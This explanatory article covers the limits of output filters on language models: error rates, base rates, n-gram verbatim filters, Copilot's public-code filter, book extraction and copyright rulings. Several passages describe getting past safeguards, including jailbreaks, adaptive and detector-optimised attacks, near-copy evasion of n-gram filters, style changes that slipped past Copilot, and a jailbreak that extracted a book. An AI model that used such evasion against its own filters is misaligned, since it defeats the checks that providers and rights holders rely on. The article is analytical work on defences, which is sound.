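# Limits of output filtering for preventing harmful content from language models

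## What an output filter does and how its errors are counted

An output filter is a program that checks what a language model has written and decides whether the user may see it. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from enormous collections of text that cover topics such as poisons, malicious software and methods of self-harm, so they can produce text that the companies running them do not want to give users. Companies train their models to refuse requests for such text. Because that training sometimes fails, many companies also add separate checks, and the output filter is the last one before the user sees the text.

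Some output filters work fairly mechanically. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which documents the filters on the company's Azure cloud service, describes one that detects known song lyrics, recipes and articles by matching output against stored texts. A filter against harmful instructions has no complete collection to match against. It has to classify an answer by what it means, or by what somebody could do with it, even when nobody foresaw the request.

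### One exchange, from request to reply

An input filter checks a user's request before the model answers it, and either blocks the request or lets it through. The model then writes its answer as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), and an output filter checks them on their way to the user. One program can do both jobs. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, describes a filter that works as a relay, with every request and every answer passing through it. The Singapore government's AI Guardian platform offers developers a classifier, a model trained on examples to score how likely a text is to be harmful, and *LionGuard 2* (2025) shows it screening both prompts and answers.

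An output filter is useful even when an input filter has already checked the request, because the input filter decides before the answer exists. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out that a cleverly worded request can slip past an input filter, and that the answer to an innocent request can drift into operational detail as the model writes it. Conversely, an alarming request often gets a harmless answer because the model declines or redirects the user.

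Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of filter placement in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*. Annotators wrote 1,250 prompts, with a deliberately high share of sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered them, and people labelled the results. The team then applied Azure's filter to the requests, to the answers, or to both. An answer counted as useful if it was safe and relevant, and this included refusals that engaged with the request.

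| Set-up in the test by Hu and colleagues | Exchanges blocked | Harmful answer shown | Useful answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 3.68% | 94.00% |
| Input filter only | 49.76% | 1.28% | 47.84% |
| Output filter only | 9.60% | 2.40% | 85.68% |
| Both filters | 52.08% | 0.96% | 45.84% |
| Output filter with rewriting | 0.24% | 2.40% | 95.04% |

With no filter, fewer than 4% of these provocative prompts produced a harmful answer, so the models' own training had left few harmful answers for the output filter to catch. The filter caught about a third of them. The input filter scored much worse than the output filter on usefulness, but much of the gap arose because the scoring penalized it for blocking harmful requests that the model would have refused politely and relevantly. The input filter blocked people who had asked something safe in 3.28% of exchanges, and the output filter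 did so in 2.08%, a much smaller difference.

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. A filter that waits for the whole answer has the full context, but it keeps the user waiting. The Polish system can instead hold back each sentence until it is complete, check it and release it. *HaloGuard 2.0* gives every token its own probability of being unsafe, so that the system can end the stream when the answer turns harmful. A first version, trained on conventional data, had learned to judge the request instead of the answer, and it handled only 13.9% of matched pairs of safe and unsafe answers correctly. Its developers had to train it further on about 106,000 answers built around its mistakes.

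When Azure's filter is down or too slow, Microsoft sends the answer out unchecked. The accompanying data includes an error note, but developers may not look at it.

### What happens to a flagged answer

The simplest response to flagged content is to block it. On Azure, a flagged request returns an error message, and a flagged answer normally comes back empty. If the answer was already streaming, it stops partway, and the user keeps the text that had arrived. A less drastic option is to remove only the flagged part. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents lets developers add this step, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI companies offer.

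In the system that Hu and colleagues built, a second model rewrites each flagged answer, and the same filter checks the new version once. If the filter flags that version too, the system blocks the answer. Rewriting reduced the share of blocked exchanges from 9.60% to 0.24%. The same 30 harmful answers reached the user with or without rewriting, because the filter had never flagged them. Rewriting also removed crisis-line details from some answers on subjects close to self-harm.

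The fourth option is fallback, which sends the flagged request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes this arrangement for the company's strongest public models. When a classifier flags a request, such as one about building software exploits, an older Opus model answers instead and the user sees a notice. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger the switch. Requests that try to extract the model's private reasoning are blocked without fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, written for developers, explains that a classifier can stop an exchange before the first token or in the middle of an answer, and advises discarding any partial answer.

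All four responses assume that the harm is in the text and that the filter catches it in time. The second assumption fails for agents, which are models that call tools and act on the results. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives the example of stolen data, which cannot be recalled once an agent has sent it.

### How filtering differs from teaching a model to refuse

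When a chatbot replies that it can't help, the user often cannot tell whether a filter blocked the answer or the model itself declined, although the two mechanisms are quite different. Developers teach a model to refuse by adjusting the model itself. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes two common methods, which are further training on people's ratings of the model's answers and further training on harmful requests paired with harmless replies. Afterwards the model tends to write refusals where it once wrote instructions, but a refusal is still text to which the model assigned a high probability.

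An output filter is separate from the model and can block what the model writes. Programmers can distinguish a block from the model's own refusal because, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a block by a classifier arrives with a special stop code, while a refusal by the model arrives as an ordinary answer. A company can also replace a filter without retraining the model. Most deployed systems use both a filter and a model trained to refuse. Pramod and colleagues call the model's trained refusals brittle, which is the usual argument for adding a filter.

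### A formal definition

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, wrote down what a filter is supposed to do. Take all the strings of text that anyone could form from a given set of tokens. The provider's rules pick out a subset P, the permitted strings. The filter is then a function f that acts on a string x:

f(x) = x, if x is in P
f(x) = x′, otherwise, where x′ is some other string in P

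An output filter passes permitted text through unchanged and replaces anything else with a permitted substitute. The substitute can be a stock refusal, a rewritten answer or a weaker model's answer, provided that it is in P, the set of permitted texts. Practical systems don't guarantee this, because the second check on a rewritten answer shows only that the filter did not flag it.

The provider can draw the boundary of P using what Glukhov and colleagues call syntactic and semantic rules. A syntactic rule concerns the presence of a pattern, such as a requirement that the text contain no ethnic slur from a given list. A computer can check this by searching the text for the listed words. A semantic rule concerns what the text means or enables, such as a requirement that it give no instructions for illegal activities. Two texts with no word in common can both break a semantic rule, and a text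 full of alarming words can comply with it. The impossibility theorems that Glukhov and colleagues prove rely mainly on this distinction.

The definition is narrower than some real systems in two ways, both acknowledged in the paper. It covers only filters that classify one string at a time, without access to the request or earlier answers, and it excludes methods that inspect the model's internal workings. It is also idealized, because the function f identifies exactly which strings are in P, while a working filter can only estimate this.

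### Two kinds of mistake

A filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless exchange that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. Most semantic filters produce a score and block anything above a threshold that the provider chooses. Azure's filter sorts text into four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high) and by default blocks medium and high.

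Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) treats them as the type I and type II errors of statistical testing, and notes that making a monitor quicker to flag raises the rate of false alarms. Companies sometimes accept more false alarms on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set its cybersecurity classifiers to block requests it knows are probably benign, as a safety margin, so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

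Counting a filter's errors requires someone to decide what is harmful, and people disagree about that. *GLiGuard* (2026) reviews the false positives of the classifier it presents. Some were clear mistakes about figurative language, such as "burn it down". In a notable portion of the others, the classifier had flagged prompts about lethal methods or covert poisoning that the benchmark labeled safe, and the developers thought the benchmark was wrong.

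### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Providers also need to know a filter's precision, the share of its blocks that are correct. Precision depends on how common harmful content is in the traffic, and people tend to misjudge this effect.

In a hypothetical example, a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The filter catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. It therefore catches 95 harmful exchanges, misses 5, and blocks about 5,000 harmless ones. Only 95 of the roughly 5,095 blocked exchanges are harmful, so the filter's precision is under 2%.

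Now give the same filter a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless exchanges. It catches 950, wrongly flags 5, and has a precision above 99%. Nothing about the filter has changed. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula, where π is the share of cases that are harmful, R the share of harmful cases that the filter catches, and F the share of harmless cases that it flags:

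precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless F is tiny too. In the invented example, half of the blocks would be correct only if the filter wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless exchange in 10,500.

Overlooking this is known as the base-rate fallacy, the term *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses, and it is an easy mistake to make when reading published test results. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of programs that detect when an attacker has hijacked an AI agent. In the test sets that mixed attacks with normal activity, attacks made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. One of their own detectors would rank a random attacked session above a random clean one about 88% of the time. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

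*Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, cites precision figures of 11.4%, 31.6% and 77.7% for three other classifiers on real user traffic, where a few percent of the inputs were harmful. It warns that a filter that flags inputs readily can score well on a test set with many harmful inputs but do badly on real traffic, so rankings on such a test set do not carry over to real use. Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 inputs from two days of a live product. With filters on both inputs and outputs, the system blocked about 224 exchanges, and an automatic grader had rated the user's request safe in about 178 of them. That count is only a rough guide to the number of mistaken blocks, because privacy rules kept people from checking the grades and a safe request can still lead to a harmful answer.

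A filter with low precision can still be useful. The one in the invented example stopped 95 harmful answers out of 100 and wrongly flagged one harmless exchange in 200. Whether those error rates are acceptable depends on what a single miss could lead to, so the answer differs for rude jokes and biological weapons. For this reason, evaluators often fix the tolerable rate of false positives first and then measure how much harmful content the filter catches. Pramod and colleagues do so with a ceiling of 10%, which would permit nearly 100,000 wrong flags in the invented traffic.

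### Accidental exposure and deliberate attack

The calculations so far assume that harmful exchanges occur at random. This is true for people who ask about something like a medication or a news story and get a dangerous answer they never wanted. Alt and colleagues use "user" only for people whom a risk may affect, and "attacker" for those who deliberately try to get information or actions that the system should deny them. For accidental exposure, the rate of false negatives is a good measure of protection, because 5 misses in a million exchanges means that very few people encounter one.

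An attacker tries to get harmful output past the filter, which counts as a miss. The usual tool is a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a system to produce what its safeguards should block. Many jailbreaks unlock only a single narrow behaviour, but a universal jailbreak, as Anthropic uses the term, unlocks a whole class of harmful answers with one prompt. Providers worry most about adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change their attempts in response.

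Persistence helps even an unskilled attacker. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the invented filter, fourteen attempts would give better than even odds of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because the attacker learns from each failure, which improves the odds, and the provider may notice and close the account. A catch rate measured on a fixed list of prompts captures neither effect. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one open classifier, WildGuard, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 80% to under 3%, but cautions that prompts optimised against a particular detector can get around such filters. Few evaluations test for this; of the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues audited, one included adaptive attackers.

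## Filters that catch copied text

Language models memorize some of their training text and sometimes repeat it. The repeated text may be a copyrighted song lyric, a programmer's code or someone's phone number. The most direct way to stop this is a verbatim filter, which blocks output that matches text in a stored collection word for word. This rule depends only on the wording, so a computer can apply it exactly.

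### How the matching works

A common design compares short overlapping runs of tokens, which computer scientists call n-grams. The letter n stands for the number of tokens in a run. The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut each protected text into every possible run of n consecutive tokens, moving along one token at a time. A text of L tokens yields L − n + 1 runs.
2. Store the runs in a form that a program can search quickly.
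3. Whenever the model proposes a new token, join it to the n − 1 tokens before it and look up the resulting run.
4. If the run is in the store, block the answer or make the model choose another token. If not, let the token through.

The program only has to look up the run that ends in the newest token, because it has already checked the earlier ones.

Take n = 5, treat each word as one token, and suppose that the whole protected collection is the sentence "The old lighthouse keeper counted every passing ship." Its eight words yield four runs:

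- the old lighthouse keeper counted
- old lighthouse keeper counted every
- lighthouse keeper counted every passing
- keeper counted every passing ship

Suppose the model has written "Each night the old lighthouse keeper" and picks "counted" as the next word. The last five words would then match the first run on the list, so the filter blocks "counted". If the filter makes the model pick again, the model might pick "logged". The filter allows that word because "the old lighthouse keeper logged" is not on the list.

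The model can then finish the sentence with "every passing ship". Each of the next three runs contains "logged", so none of them is on the list either. The user receives a sentence that shares seven of its eight words with the original, even though the filter has worked as designed. In a longer text, changing every nth token is enough to prevent any stored run from appearing intact. With n = 10, a copy can keep 90% of its tokens in place and still pass the filter.

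A smaller n would catch more of these near copies, as well as shorter copied passages, but it would also block ordinary phrases that many people have written independently.

### Storing billions of runs in a Bloom filter

The collection can be too large for a program to search again for every token. The Pile, a public training set that researchers used to test this method, holds about 800 gigabytes of text. A Bloom filter avoids the repeated search by storing a compact trace of each run instead of the run itself. It consists of a row of m bits, all initially set to 0, and k hash functions. Each hash function is a formula that turns a piece of text into a position in the row, and the same text always gives the same position.

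To store a run, the program feeds it to all k hash functions and sets the bits at the resulting positions to 1. To check a run later, it computes the positions again and looks at the bits there. If any bit is 0, the program never stored that run. If all are 1, it treats the run as a match.

This check always catches a stored run, because storing the run sets its k bits to 1 and nothing resets them to 0.

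The opposite error does happen, because other runs may between them have set all the bits that belong to a run nobody stored. To estimate how often, suppose the filter holds N runs. Storing them produced kN hash results, and each one missed a given bit with probability 1 − 1/m. The bit is therefore still 0 with probability (1 − 1/m)^(kN), which is very close to e^(−kN/m). The chance that all k bits of a new run are 1 is then about:

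(1 − e^(−kN/m))^k

The formula treats the bits as independent, which is nearly true in a large filter. It gives a false-positive rate of about 0.8% with ten bits per stored run and seven hash functions. If the operator stores twice as many runs in the same filter, leaving five bits for each, the rate rises to about 14%.

Even a 1% false-match rate would be far too high for a filter that blocks whole answers. An answer of 500 tokens requires nearly 500 checks, and if the errors were independent, fewer than one original answer in a hundred would get through without a false match. The operator could lower the rate to one in a million by using about 29 bits per run, confirm each apparent match against the real text, or reduce the harm done by each false match.

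### MemFree decoding

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) took this third option in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*. Before a model chooses its next token, it gives every possible token a probability. Their method, MemFree decoding, sets the probability to zero for any token that would complete a stored run, and the model picks from the rest. The user sees a sentence that continues differently instead of a refusal, so a false match only rules out one word choice.

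A filter can also check the finished answer, discard it if it contains copied text, and have the model try again. This works badly when the model assigns a memorized passage a very high probability, because every new attempt produces the same text.

The team chose n = 10 and stored only the runs that occurred at least ten times in the Pile, since models mostly memorize text that is repeated in their training data. This reduced the Bloom filter to 1.6 gigabytes, from the 40.5 gigabytes needed to store every run. One processor core performed 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds.

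The researchers tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They gave the models the first 50 tokens of passages from the training data and had them write the next 50. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced more than 12,000 passages word for word without a filter, but only four with MemFree. All four occurred fewer than ten times in the training data, so the filter had never stored them.

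This protection can also block correct answers. To estimate how often, the team searched the reference answers that come with standard language tests for stored runs, since a model under MemFree could not exactly reproduce an answer containing one. Among reference summaries of US bills, 88.6% contained at least one match. Some of these matches occurred by chance, since a Bloom filter with a 1% error rate will flag something in most texts of 100 tokens. But 3% of all the ten-token runs in those summaries matched, three times the error rate, and the examples included the names of well-known statutes.

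The filter did worse in other languages. GPT-Neo's tokens suit English, so a Russian word breaks into many pieces and ten tokens cover very little text. In one Russian test, 42.9% of the ten-token runs matched. The team suggested using longer runs or excluding from the store any sources that a model may acceptably repeat, such as legal documents.

### Copies that pass the check

MemFree removed almost all exact copying, but much of the copied material still came out in altered form. The researchers measured this with BLEU, a standard score from 0 to 1 for how much two texts overlap in short word sequences. After reading examples, they counted a score above 0.75 as a copy. Without a filter, counting near copies as well as exact ones raised the number of memorized passages, at most doubling it. With MemFree on, the similarity between the model's text and the original stayed around 0.6 at every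 model size. That is below the 0.75 threshold, but the researchers also recognized memorized text in some outputs with lower scores.

GPT-Neo altered memorized text without being asked to disguise it. When the filter blocked the next memorized token, the model used a likely substitute, such as "&" for "and", a misspelling or a different punctuation mark, and then often returned to the original text. The filter fails in the same way on the lighthouse sentence.

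A second set of tests used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and two sizes of Google's PaLM, whose training data the researchers could not see. They prompted each model with the first 100 words of documents it had probably memorized, including famous speeches, song lyrics and software licences. Some prompts kept the original form, and others changed the capitals or the spacing. The later GPT-3 version continued 30 of 42 licences closely enough to count as copying when given the original text, 25 when given the text in lower case, and 13 when given it in capitals. No filter was running in this test, but the answers followed the style of the prompt, so a filter comparing exact characters would have passed many of them.

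A program can easily handle these variations by converting everything to lower case and removing the spaces before it stores or checks a run. Synonyms, renamed variables and translations are much harder, because no fixed list of conversions covers every way to restate a passage. Ippolito and colleagues expected the problem to grow as models improve, since a more capable model can keep the memorized content while following a request for a new style. They suggested plagiarism detectors, which look for approximate matches, as a source of better methods. But approximate matching also flags more original text, and someone has to decide how similar two passages must be to count as a match.

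The models in these experiments are now several generations old, so the leak rates are weak evidence about current products. But a filter that looks for exact runs of tokens will still fail to match a run with one altered token, whichever model wrote it.

### GitHub Copilot's filter for public code

The best-documented commercial filter of this kind belongs to GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. Copying was a concern from the start, and GitHub (2021) compared Copilot's suggestions with the code it was trained on. An automatic search found no significant overlap for most suggestions but flagged 473 cases. The researcher sorted these into groups and released the data, partly because others might classify the borderline cases differently.

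According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), an option introduced in June 2022 let developers block Copilot suggestions of 150 or more characters that matched public code, ignoring differences in whitespace. The current documentation still gives a length of about 150 characters, which is a few lines of code. According to GitHub, individual subscribers can choose to allow or block matching suggestions, while members of an organization inherit its setting. When the option is set to block, most Copilot products check each suggestion together with the code around it and hide it if they find a match or near match. GitHub does not explain in the documentation how close a near match has to be. Some products have no blocking mode.

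Copilot compares its suggestions with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so it may lack recently published code. It also leaves out private repositories and anything hosted elsewhere. Matches typically turn up in fewer than 1% of suggestions. Programmers who allow matches can see where the matching code came from and its licence, if Copilot found one. This is often more useful than a block, because much public code is free to reuse if the user credits the author or follows other terms, and a programmer can only do that after learning where the code came from.

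In 2022 Ippolito and colleagues tested Copilot's filter with blocking switched on. It stopped Copilot from completing a famous function from the video game Quake when they prompted for it directly. But when the prompt used a different style, such as French variable names, Copilot wrote the function in that style and the filter let it through. Even without such prompting, some copies got through because Copilot had introduced small errors or changed the capitalization. A few differed only in whitespace, which the filter was supposed to ignore. The researchers suspected that it did not treat tabs and spaces as equivalent. They showed their paper to GitHub and OpenAI before submitting it. Their results describe the filter as it was then.

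Microsoft's *Explore contractual protections in GitHub Copilot and disabling matching public code* explains that GitHub takes on legal responsibility when a suggestion is challenged as infringing, but only for customers on its business plans who have set the filter to block. GitHub evidently considers the remaining risk small enough to insure, but that is a commercial judgment about how often claims will arise. A suggestion that passes the filter may still have copyright problems.

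### Whole books from commercial chatbots

More recent research has moved from short passages to entire books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found that most of the models they examined had not memorized most books. But Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, had memorized some books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel.

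Commercial chatbots have safeguards that a downloaded model lacks. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether those safeguards stopped four systems, all since superseded, from reproducing books. They measured how much of a book each system produced in long, nearly word-for-word blocks. For the first Harry Potter novel, the figure was about 77% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% for xAI's Grok 3, both without a jailbreak. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed a jailbreak, then produced almost 96% of the book. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced about 4% before it refused to continue.

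The settings differed between the systems, so these figures do not make a fair ranking. They also measure each system as a whole, so they do not show whether a filter was missing or the model's trained refusals failed. Still, they suggest a different weakness from the one in the MemFree experiments, where GPT-Neo's copies passed the filter because they contained small changes. The book extracts contained long stretches of exact text, which a filter that had stored the novel in ten-token runs would have interrupted almost at once. Either the companies ran no such filter on those books or it did not work. The technique for stopping this kind of copying has existed since at least 2022, but it requires obtaining the protected text, storing it and checking every answer against it.

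Concord Music Group and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023, alleging among other things that Claude reproduced their lyrics. In January 2025 a federal judge in California approved an agreement between the two sides that requires Anthropic to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and apply them to new models. If the publishers find that the guardrails are failing, they can notify the company, which must investigate and reply. The agreement left the rest of the lawsuit open, and in March 2025 the judge refused the publishers' request for a preliminary injunction against training on their lyrics.

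The agreement treats leaks as faults to repair. It does not require that no lyric ever appears, which is sensible given how filters behave.

### The Munich ruling on altered lyrics

A German court ruled more strictly later that year. GEMA, a society that manages music rights, sued two OpenAI companies over nine German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT very simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a given song were, with web search switched off. The Munich Regional Court ruled mostly in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. The published judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), matters for verbatim filters because ChatGPT had reproduced all nine lyrics with changes.

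OpenAI relied on those changes to argue that nearly all the outputs were hallucinations, meaning text the model had made up, rather than reproductions. The judges compared the outputs with the originals and found the songs clearly recognizable. Their order prohibits OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics, in whole or in part, in ChatGPT's answers without GEMA's consent. It expressly includes adapted versions, so a filter that blocked only exact runs of text could work perfectly and still leave OpenAI in breach. Each violation can cost up to €250,000.

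OpenAI also argued that users can provoke a chatbot into producing lyrics, and submitted as an example a riddle of 13 questions whose answers combined to form lines from two of the songs. The court accepted that a user who provokes an output may be responsible for it. But it found that GEMA's plain questions were nothing like the riddle, and that the operator is liable for outputs produced by such simple prompts.

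The judges also held that the lyrics were present in the parameters of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that this memorization was itself a reproduction under copyright law, even though the models store probabilities instead of plain text. They compared this with an MP3 file, which is a copy of a recording even though compression has discarded part of the sound. On this reasoning, no output filter can cure the infringement, because a filter changes only what users receive. In *SoK*, a survey of memorization, Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) write that filtering may be effective against people who can reach a model only through its outputs, but that it does not remove what the model has memorized.

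The decision is not final. *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The first court declined to refer the underlying questions of EU law to the European Court of Justice and dismissed GEMA's separate claim that attributing garbled lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights.

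The same court has since applied similar reasoning to music, ruling on 31 July against the song-generation company Suno in another case brought by GEMA (LG München I, 2026). The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges found infringement in the training, the model and the outputs. It adds that their view of memorization directly contradicts a British court's ruling in a case between the picture agency Getty and Stability AI. So whether a model that has memorized a work counts as a copy of it currently depends on the country.

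### What a verbatim filter guarantees

If the filter checks every token before release, it guarantees that no stored run of n tokens appears in what the user receives. Few safeguards for language models offer a guarantee this strong. Using a Bloom filter does not weaken it, because a Bloom filter's only errors are false positives.

This protection covers only runs that are in the store, so it excludes any text shorter than n tokens and any text the operator never collected. The stored text and the output also have to be in the same form. The same word can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way, so a filter that compares tokens could treat two identical sentences as different. Comparing characters avoids that problem.

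The guarantee does not cover close paraphrase or determine whether an output is lawful. Hartmann and colleagues note that a direct translation, a story retold in a new setting, or fan fiction that borrows another author's characters may infringe copyright. None of these has to share a run of ten tokens with the original. A verbatim filter also blocks text that anyone may quote, such as a presidential speech, as readily as a pop lyric if both are in the store. US law permits some unlicensed copying as fair use, depending partly on its purpose, such as whether it is educational or commercial. Comparing runs of tokens does not reveal that purpose.

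## Why harmful instructions cannot be matched against a list

A verbatim filter only has to check whether a sequence of tokens is in its store. Blocking harmful instructions is different from that task in almost every way.

| | Copied text | Harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| What the filter should block | Passages from particular works | Any answer that would help someone do serious harm |
| What it compares the output with | A stored collection of those works | A written policy, or patterns learned from labelled examples |
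| Who decides whether a match is correct | Anyone who compares the two texts | People or models applying the policy, who may disagree |
| What rewording does | Gets text past the filter, but also makes it less of a copy | May get text past the filter, and leaves the instructions as useful as before |
| What a miss costs | Usually money, which the company can pay afterwards | Anything from nothing to deaths |
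| What a wrong block costs | Often one word choice, or a quotation available elsewhere | Information that somebody may need, such as safety advice |

The most important difference is that instructions work equally well in any wording the reader understands. Someone who rewords a song lyric thoroughly enough no longer has the lyric, which partly defeats the purpose of getting past the filter.

### The same instructions in countless forms

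If a harmless set of instructions for removing limescale from a kettle has ten steps, and a writer can phrase each step in five ways, there are 5^10 versions, or nearly ten million. With twenty steps there are about 95 trillion. All of these versions clean the kettle, and the count doesn't include other languages or other orders of the steps.

The format can change too. Alt and colleagues note that language models produce tables and program code as well as prose, and they list paraphrasing, translating and converting code between programming languages among ordinary uses. A user who wants a different version can ask the model for one, even in a cipher.

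An operator could try comparing texts by meaning instead of wording. A program can convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects, and flag any answer whose embedding is close to that of a stored example. This handles synonyms and, to some extent, translation. But a page that warns against scrubbing a kettle with steel wool is close in subject to a page that recommends it, so the filter can confuse the two. The operator also has to choose how close an answer must be to a stored example before it is flagged, which makes the filter a classifier with a threshold instead of a simple lookup.

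A list of forbidden requests has a different weakness from a list of forbidden answers. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared labels for requests with labels for whole exchanges and found that they disagreed in a large share of cases, mostly because a model had given a safe answer to a request labelled malicious. Whether a given request led to a harmful answer also depended on the model, so a list of dangerous requests that suits one model may not suit its successor.

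### Requests that nobody anticipated

An operator who discovers that a song is missing from the store can solve the problem by adding it, but harmful instructions can concern things that don't exist yet when developers build the filter. If a studio releases an online game next month and a player asks a chatbot how to cheat in it, no list compiled today can contain the answer. A classifier trained on cheating instructions for older games may well recognize the new ones, but nobody can measure its accuracy on them until such requests arrive.

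Developers have to set a filter's thresholds without knowing what kind of traffic a request will come from. For this reason, *HaloGuard 2.0* used a single decision rule for all its tests. The share of unsafe answers in its six English test sets ranged from 16.7% to 57.4%. Tuning the thresholds separately for each set would have raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and the share of harmful answers caught, by about three points, but a filter in real use could not be tuned this way. Even with the single rule, the scores are probably slightly too high, because the thresholds were chosen using the same test sets.

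### Who is asking and what the answer adds

The sentence "The family is away until Sunday, and the spare key is under the blue flowerpot" helps the neighbour who waters the plants, but it would also help a burglar. Any filter that reads only this sentence will get one of the two cases wrong.

*LiSA* (2026), a paper on filters that learn from reported mistakes, uses two collections of privacy cases in its tests, partly because small differences in context can change the correct label. Giving a filter the whole conversation helps with such cases, but the conversation contains only what the user chose to type, and users can lie about who they are.

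The harm also depends on what the user already knows. A lock with five digits has 100,000 possible combinations. Someone who knows none of the digits and learns that the last one is 7 still has 10,000 combinations to try, but someone who already knows the other four can open the lock at once. The answer is the same in both cases, and the filter usually cannot tell which person asked. Conversely, an answer on an alarming subject may add nothing to what any encyclopedia contains.

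Much knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Alt and colleagues consider it a benefit that language models can find known flaws in program code, explain them and show how attackers could exploit them. A programmer may need that explanation to decide which flaw to fix first, but an attacker could use the same text to break in.

More careful wording can't separate these two readers, because both need the same facts. The provider can answer both, block both, or try to find out who is asking. The choice depends on how many of those asking are likely to be attackers and how much damage one attacker could do. Anthropic made one such judgment with its cybersecurity classifiers, which block some requests that the company knows are probably benign. Another company could understand the same text equally well and reasonably let it through.

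### How far people agree on what is harmful

Developers need labelled examples to train and test a semantic filter, and the labellers often disagree. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two people give the same label. That share can be misleading when nearly everything is harmless, because two people who rarely label anything harmful will agree most of the time by chance. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

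κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two people agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed if each had assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

The two human labellers in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* agreed on 92.57% of exchanges, but their kappa was only 0.664. One marked 161 exchanges as harmful and the other marked 103. These figures imply that there were 1,050 exchanges, of which both labellers marked 93 as harmful and exactly one marked another 78. So when at least one labeller saw harm, the other agreed only slightly more than half the time. A filter that perfectly reproduced the first labeller's labels would have a precision of just 58% when measured against the second's.

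Agreement can be much better than this. For *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people used the same scoring guide to check 185 answers to harmful requests. Both gave a definite label in 183 cases, and they agreed on whether the answer was unsafe in 182 of them (kappa = 0.963).

Labellers can disagree widely about whether an answer is harmful. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, the average kappa for answers, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.31, and labellers disagreed about 143 of 525 answers. They agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping. Their kappa was 0.09, barely better than chance, on whether an answer was harmful because it expressed pity. When they rated the requests, each labeller gave the highest harm ratings to categories that matched their own experience of disability. The disagreement seems to come more from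 different views of what counts as harm than from carelessness.

People still disagree when they have a written rule to apply. The people who checked *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, saw each text together with the rule it might break. Their individual judgments matched the benchmark's labels 81.6% of the time overall, but only 72.6% for answers the developers had designed to fall near the policy line. A language model produced the labels, so some of the mismatches may be its errors.

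AI labellers also disagree with each other. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared several of them on BeaverTails, a collection of labelled questions and answers. Every pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the samples. According to the paper, human labellers would probably differ more, and relabelling the collection with different people could change an estimated 3,000 to 6,000 labels.

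Some of the measured disagreement doesn't matter for filtering. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), people rated answers from four models, and the most common dispute was whether an answer was a complete refusal or a harmless reply, both of which a filter should let through. Labels can also be useful when people dispute them. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled requests that a strong classifier had got wrong, and agreed with a kappa of only 0.55. Training a classifier on their combined labels instead of the original ones still raised its F1 score from 0.800 to 0.811. Adding their notes on what the user intended raised it to 0.822.

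Benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare filters and models, differ too. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ran several, each with its own prompts and scoring method. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average unsafe score was 0.20 for JailbreakBench, 0.21 for StrongREJECT, 0.57 for HarmEval and 0.97 for ForbiddenQuestions.

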